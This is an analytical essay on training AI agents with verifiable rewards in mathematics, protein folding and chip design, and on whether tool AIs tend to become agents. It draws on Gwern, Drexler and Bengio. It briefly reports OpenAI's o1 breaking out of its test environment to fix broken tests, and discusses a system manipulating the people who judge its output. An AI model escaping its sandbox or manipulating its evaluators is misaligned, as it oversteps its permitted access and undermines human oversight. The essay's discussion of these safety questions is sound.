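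In mathematics, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (ByteDance, 2025) describes an agent that can send Lean one lemma at a time, search Mathlib and run Python, with up to 28 tool calls per attempt. The developers first taught it the format of these calls from synthetic examples, then gave it a reward of 1 if Lean verified a complete proof and −1 otherwise. Over more than 1,000 training steps, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%.

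The average number of tool calls fell at the same time, from about 15 to 10. The developers think the agent had learned to avoid redundant trial and error and had absorbed some of what it used to look up. It still adapted its searches to the problem, searching Mathlib about ten times per attempt on graduate-level problems that rely heavily on the library, compared with once or twice on PutnamBench. The reward had no term for tool use, but training seems to have improved how the agent used its tools.

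By itself, the agent solved 359 of PutnamBench's 660 problems. The previous version had solved 331 with a more elaborate procedure that used 18 days of GPU time per problem. ByteDance then combined the agent with two other models, one that writes informal proofs and one that turns them into outlines of lemmas. Together, the three models solved 88% of the problems.

Lean's automatic check was enough to train an agent to prove lemmas, but it could supply only part of the reward for the outline writer. Lean can confirm that the lemmas together imply the theorem, but not that an unproved lemma is true or easier than the original problem, so the developers used language models to judge both.

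Developers now use similar rewards beyond mathematics. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains agents for Atlassian's office software with a program that checks the commands they issue, including the values and order. ProCredit reruns a task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the change in the fraction passed. A turn that raises the passed checks from one to three out of four earns 0.5, even if the attempt later fails. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a formal language to derive such rewards for open-ended agent tasks, so proof-checking techniques now help train agents that don't write proofs.

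Training on problems with no connection to the outside world may also help produce agents that act in it. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) trained a small language model with programs that could judge each of its moves in three games. Of the training mixtures compared, the one that combined all three games with mathematics gave the best results on agentic tasks. This is limited evidence from a small model.

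Developers can train agents without automatic checks. *CM2* (2026) trains tool-using agents on tasks that lack such checks by scoring each turn against a list of yes-or-no criteria. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) uses no verifier and rewards turns that increase the model's own support for outcomes that seem reliable. Training with automatic checks also doesn't always produce an agent. For example, developers can use results from the proof checker Lean to train a network that writes whole proofs in one pass. Automatic checks encourage agency when developers also give the model a series of actions to choose from.

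*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective, whatever their engineers want. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The drop in Seed-Prover's tool calls isn't evidence against this claim, because an agent that reaches its goal in fewer steps is no less goal-directed. But the Seed-Prover experiment shows no sign of a goal beyond getting a proof accepted.

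### Solved examples

Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key. The Protein Data Bank was the answer key for AlphaFold 2, so training the model required no new experiments.

Of the four features, only a large answer key can remove the programmed search from the producer, though the network may still learn its own search. Direct prediction is also starting to take fewer steps. AlphaFold 3 refines its coordinates in many steps, but in *DCFold*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a model that generates the structure in one step with about the same accuracy.

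Direct prediction works less well when solved examples are few or unlike the new problem, as with chip layouts and antibodies. Mathlib contains many proofs, but a conjecture often stays open because familiar arguments don't settle it. Drug developers face expensive checks, as protein scientists do, but have far fewer solved examples. A successful trial for one disease is also often a poor guide to another, so they have to run new trials and respond to the results.

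### Isolation and specification

The comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* include two criteria for safe tasks. DaemonicSigil's was that the task be isolated from the real world, and by that criterion a safe system could probably solve even the Riemann hypothesis. Garrett Baker's was that designers must either fully specify their goal for everything the AI can model or verify that its suggestions will have no disastrous effects. Both criteria concern whether a system is dangerous, not whether it contains an optimizer, but they help explain why a chess program's search is harmless.

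A mathematical problem can be isolated from the outside world even when the system working on it is not. For example, the agents that improved the bound on the zeros of the zeta function ran shell commands and downloaded papers.

The checker also has to be isolated. Another commenter, JBlack, thought that asking for a poem as good as Shakespeare's was riskier than asking for a proof, because the standard depends on people's reactions and manipulating readers might be easier than writing the poem. This risk remains even though a poem is a one-shot deliverable and contains no optimizer.

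Baker's criterion is stricter and more useful because it depends on what the AI can model, not on the problem's subject. Baker added that designers would have to stop the AI from inferring that a wider environment exists. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaChip's policy appear to meet this condition, since they were trained only on data about molecules or circuits. A prover built on a language model fails it, however narrow the theorem, because its training text describes the outside world. A formal statement fully specifies what counts as an answer, but it doesn't specify what the prover should avoid doing during its search.

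The alternative, verifying effects, has a similar gap. Baker suggested in the same thread that designers could make chess and mathematics safe by allowing only chess moves or proofs as actions. But a prover with a command line can take many other actions. Lean's kernel doesn't check those, so someone has to restrict or inspect them separately.

### Do tools tend to become agents?

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such restrictions are unstable, because agents are better than tools even at purely intellectual work. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI could resemble Google Maps. A tool in Karnofsky's sense calculates which action would score best and shows the result to a person, who can use or ignore it, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action.

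The case for letting AI act without human review is partly economic. If human review takes up half the time of a process, improving the AI can at most double the process's speed, so competitors have a reason to remove the reviewer. The less familiar argument is that acting can make a system more intelligent, because it can improve its answers by choosing which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run.

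Suppose a researcher wants to find, to within 1 °C, the single temperature between 0 and 1,000 °C at which a material changes form. A plan fixed in advance needs about 1,000 measurements, one at each degree. A system that uses each result to choose the next temperature can start at 500 °C, rule out half the range, and repeat. It needs only 10 measurements, because 2^10 is 1,024. Gwern cites theoretical results of the same form for machine learning, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of *ε* from roughly 1/*ε* to roughly log(1/*ε*).

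Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can choose to just answer, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The assumption matters in practice because an agent with misleading feedback can do worse than a tool that ignores that feedback.

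The essay also counts many things as actions. One is attention, by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input, and this would make AlphaFold 2 partly an agent. Another is stopping a clinical trial early once the results are clear. But statisticians can write a stopping rule before the trial begins, and the temperature search needs only a few lines of code. These examples show the value of responding to observations, which a simple controller can do, but not that the controller needs broad goals or a wide choice of actions.

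The strongest evidence for the argument comes from mathematics, where teams of agents now lead on the hardest problems, but protein folding allows a more controlled test. In *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction*, an agent chooses which related sequences to give AlphaFold 3, reads the resulting confidence scores, and revises its choice. On 278 interfaces between proteins, this raised the average DockQ score from 0.584 with the standard input to 0.604. For the only 19 interfaces between proteins from different species, the average rose from 0.465 to 0.612, and on a separate set of 99 such interfaces it rose from 0.482 to 0.562.

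The improvement can come from trimming the alignment, as it did for one complex that included an artificial protein with no natural counterparts in other species. The standard alignment had 16,384 rows, and 84.5% of them covered only that protein. The resulting prediction was almost entirely wrong, with a DockQ of 0.048. When the agent cut the alignment to 425 rows, the score rose to 0.866.

The experiment also measured how much the agent's benefit depends on the checker. When the agent could see only AlphaFold 3's confidence, the best input it tried was 0.035 better than the standard one on average, but it often failed to pick that input at the end, so its final gain was 41% smaller. When it could see the true DockQ scores, its final gain was 0.059, almost three times as large. Gwern's prediction therefore holds even with unreliable feedback, but the advantage of acting is much smaller.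 The main comparison was with fixed recipes, so it is unclear how well a simple program would do if it tried several alignments and kept the one with the highest confidence.

*AgentFold* tests the claim that agents are better at designing networks. Its starting model had an average LDDT of 0.232 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 36 trials, the agents' best design reached 0.285. A version that used the same language models but chose its actions at random reached 0.260, so about half of the improvement didn't depend on the agents' choice of what to try next. The model was compact and trained on only 1,000 protein chains. The agents might find it harder to improve a state-of-the-art system.

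Chip layout fits the argument less well. Jeff Dean of Google listed decisions that learned systems could take over from hand-written rules, including the physical placement of circuits, and Gwern repeats the list. AlphaChip used a learned system for placement but did not clearly beat simulated annealing. The newer agents that operate commercial chip-design programs are a better example, because each timing report gives them new information.

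In materials science, GNoME improved by training on simulations it had selected, which supports Gwern's point about choosing data, although GNoME followed a fixed procedure. Self-driving laboratories choose real experiments, but one of them, the A-Lab, got most of its successes from its initial recipes.

### Specialised tools inside agents

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern lists as an opposing view, argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Protein folding illustrates why they might. Training a predictor takes a lot of computation, but afterwards it can predict new structures in minutes. An agent that worked out each fold from first principles would have to start over for every protein, and the coding agents in Dream-Folding-Bench did much worse than AlphaFold 3 when they had no similar structure to copy.

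Agents can avoid this by calling the predictor. *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design* (Kim and Romero, 2026) tests agents on 76 design tasks and describes modern protein design as a combination of generative models, structure predictors and physics-based scoring, with a lot of exploration and filtering. An agent can decide what to try and which results to keep, while networks without goals supply most of the knowledge about proteins. This fits both Drexler's view of the components and Gwern's view of the whole. But an agent still produces the designs, and using a passive folding network doesn't limit what else the agent can do.

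A tool can also lead people to create an agent by recommending one. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan that stays within its owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, possibly the most useful, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. As in the paperclip story, this depends on the tool being free to recommend such a plan.

Bengio and colleagues think that even choosing experiments doesn't require an agent. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probabilities of different explanations without pursuing goals in the world, and they argue that people can use those probabilities to design experiments. Its training objective would not depend on its interactions with the real world, so training would not reward it for influencing events.

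This answers Gwern's point about experiments as long as people decide whether to run them. If a program automatically carried out every suggestion and returned the results, the whole loop could become an agent, for the reason Bengio and colleagues themselves give about language models in loops. Having people decide avoids this but slows the research, and the delay matters more as the AI and the laboratory robots get faster.
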